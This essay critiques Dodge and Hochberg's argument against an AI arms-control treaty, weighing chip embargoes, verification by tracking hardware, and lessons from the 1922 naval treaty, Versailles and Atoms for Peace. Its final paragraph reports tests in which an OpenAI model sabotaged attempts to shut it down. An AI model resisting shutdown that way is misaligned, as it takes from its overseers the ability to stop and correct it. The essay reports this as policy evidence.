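Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose limiting AI by treaty. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In their view, China wants limits because it is behind and slowing the leader would help it catch up. They think inspectors could not help much, since the same model can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They want the United States instead to deny China chips, machines and rented compute as broadly as it can, and to move as fast as possible itself.

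China would probably gain from limits on the leading country in AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead. But the United States also gave up a large lead in 1922, and got a fifteen-year pause in battleship building in return. Losing the lead is therefore a decisive reason to reject a treaty only if China offers nothing worth that loss.

Their claim about American law is weaker. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, although the rule was formally in force. A president who wanted to ignore a limit on AI might well do something similar. Dodge and Hochberg have some evidence for their worry that the United States would be bound too tightly, but a Chinese negotiator would also have some evidence for worrying that it would not be bound at all.

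Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can tell from the outside what a model is doing, but to verify the draft's limits on training, inspectors would mainly need to find the chips and see how their owners use them. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible of the chokepoints. Their policy also depends on tracking chips, since the United States can't deny them to China without knowing where they end up. If chips are too hard to trace for an agreement, they are also too hard to trace for a strict embargo, and an agreement would at least allow inspectors into China.

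The article's historical cases are more useful as warnings. The Allies knew about Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to act on them. Governments could likewise lack the will to enforce an AI agreement or a chip embargo. The American "Atoms for Peace" program of 1953 offered other countries nuclear technology for peaceful use, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programs. Selling chips as a reward for joining a treaty carries a similar risk, though a smaller one if the chips become obsolete in a few years and the machines stay under stricter control.

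Dodge and Hochberg cite other researchers' estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, which presumably means that they would lose half their force in that time. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of the article. If the estimates are right, the United States would have to use its shrinking advantage fairly soon, either to get ahead or to trade it for something more lasting.

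Much of the disagreement is about where the danger lies. If it lies mainly in what China would do with powerful AI, then denying China chips while racing ahead makes sense, and a treaty that slows the United States is a bad deal. Scher and colleagues think a sufficiently powerful system would threaten everyone, whoever built it. If so, an embargo on China would leave out American AI development, which is more advanced. Dodge and Hochberg take a mixed position. They describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, and say that controlling the spread of such systems is incredibly important. But they would apply the controls only to America's adversaries, so American developers such as OpenAI would not be covered.
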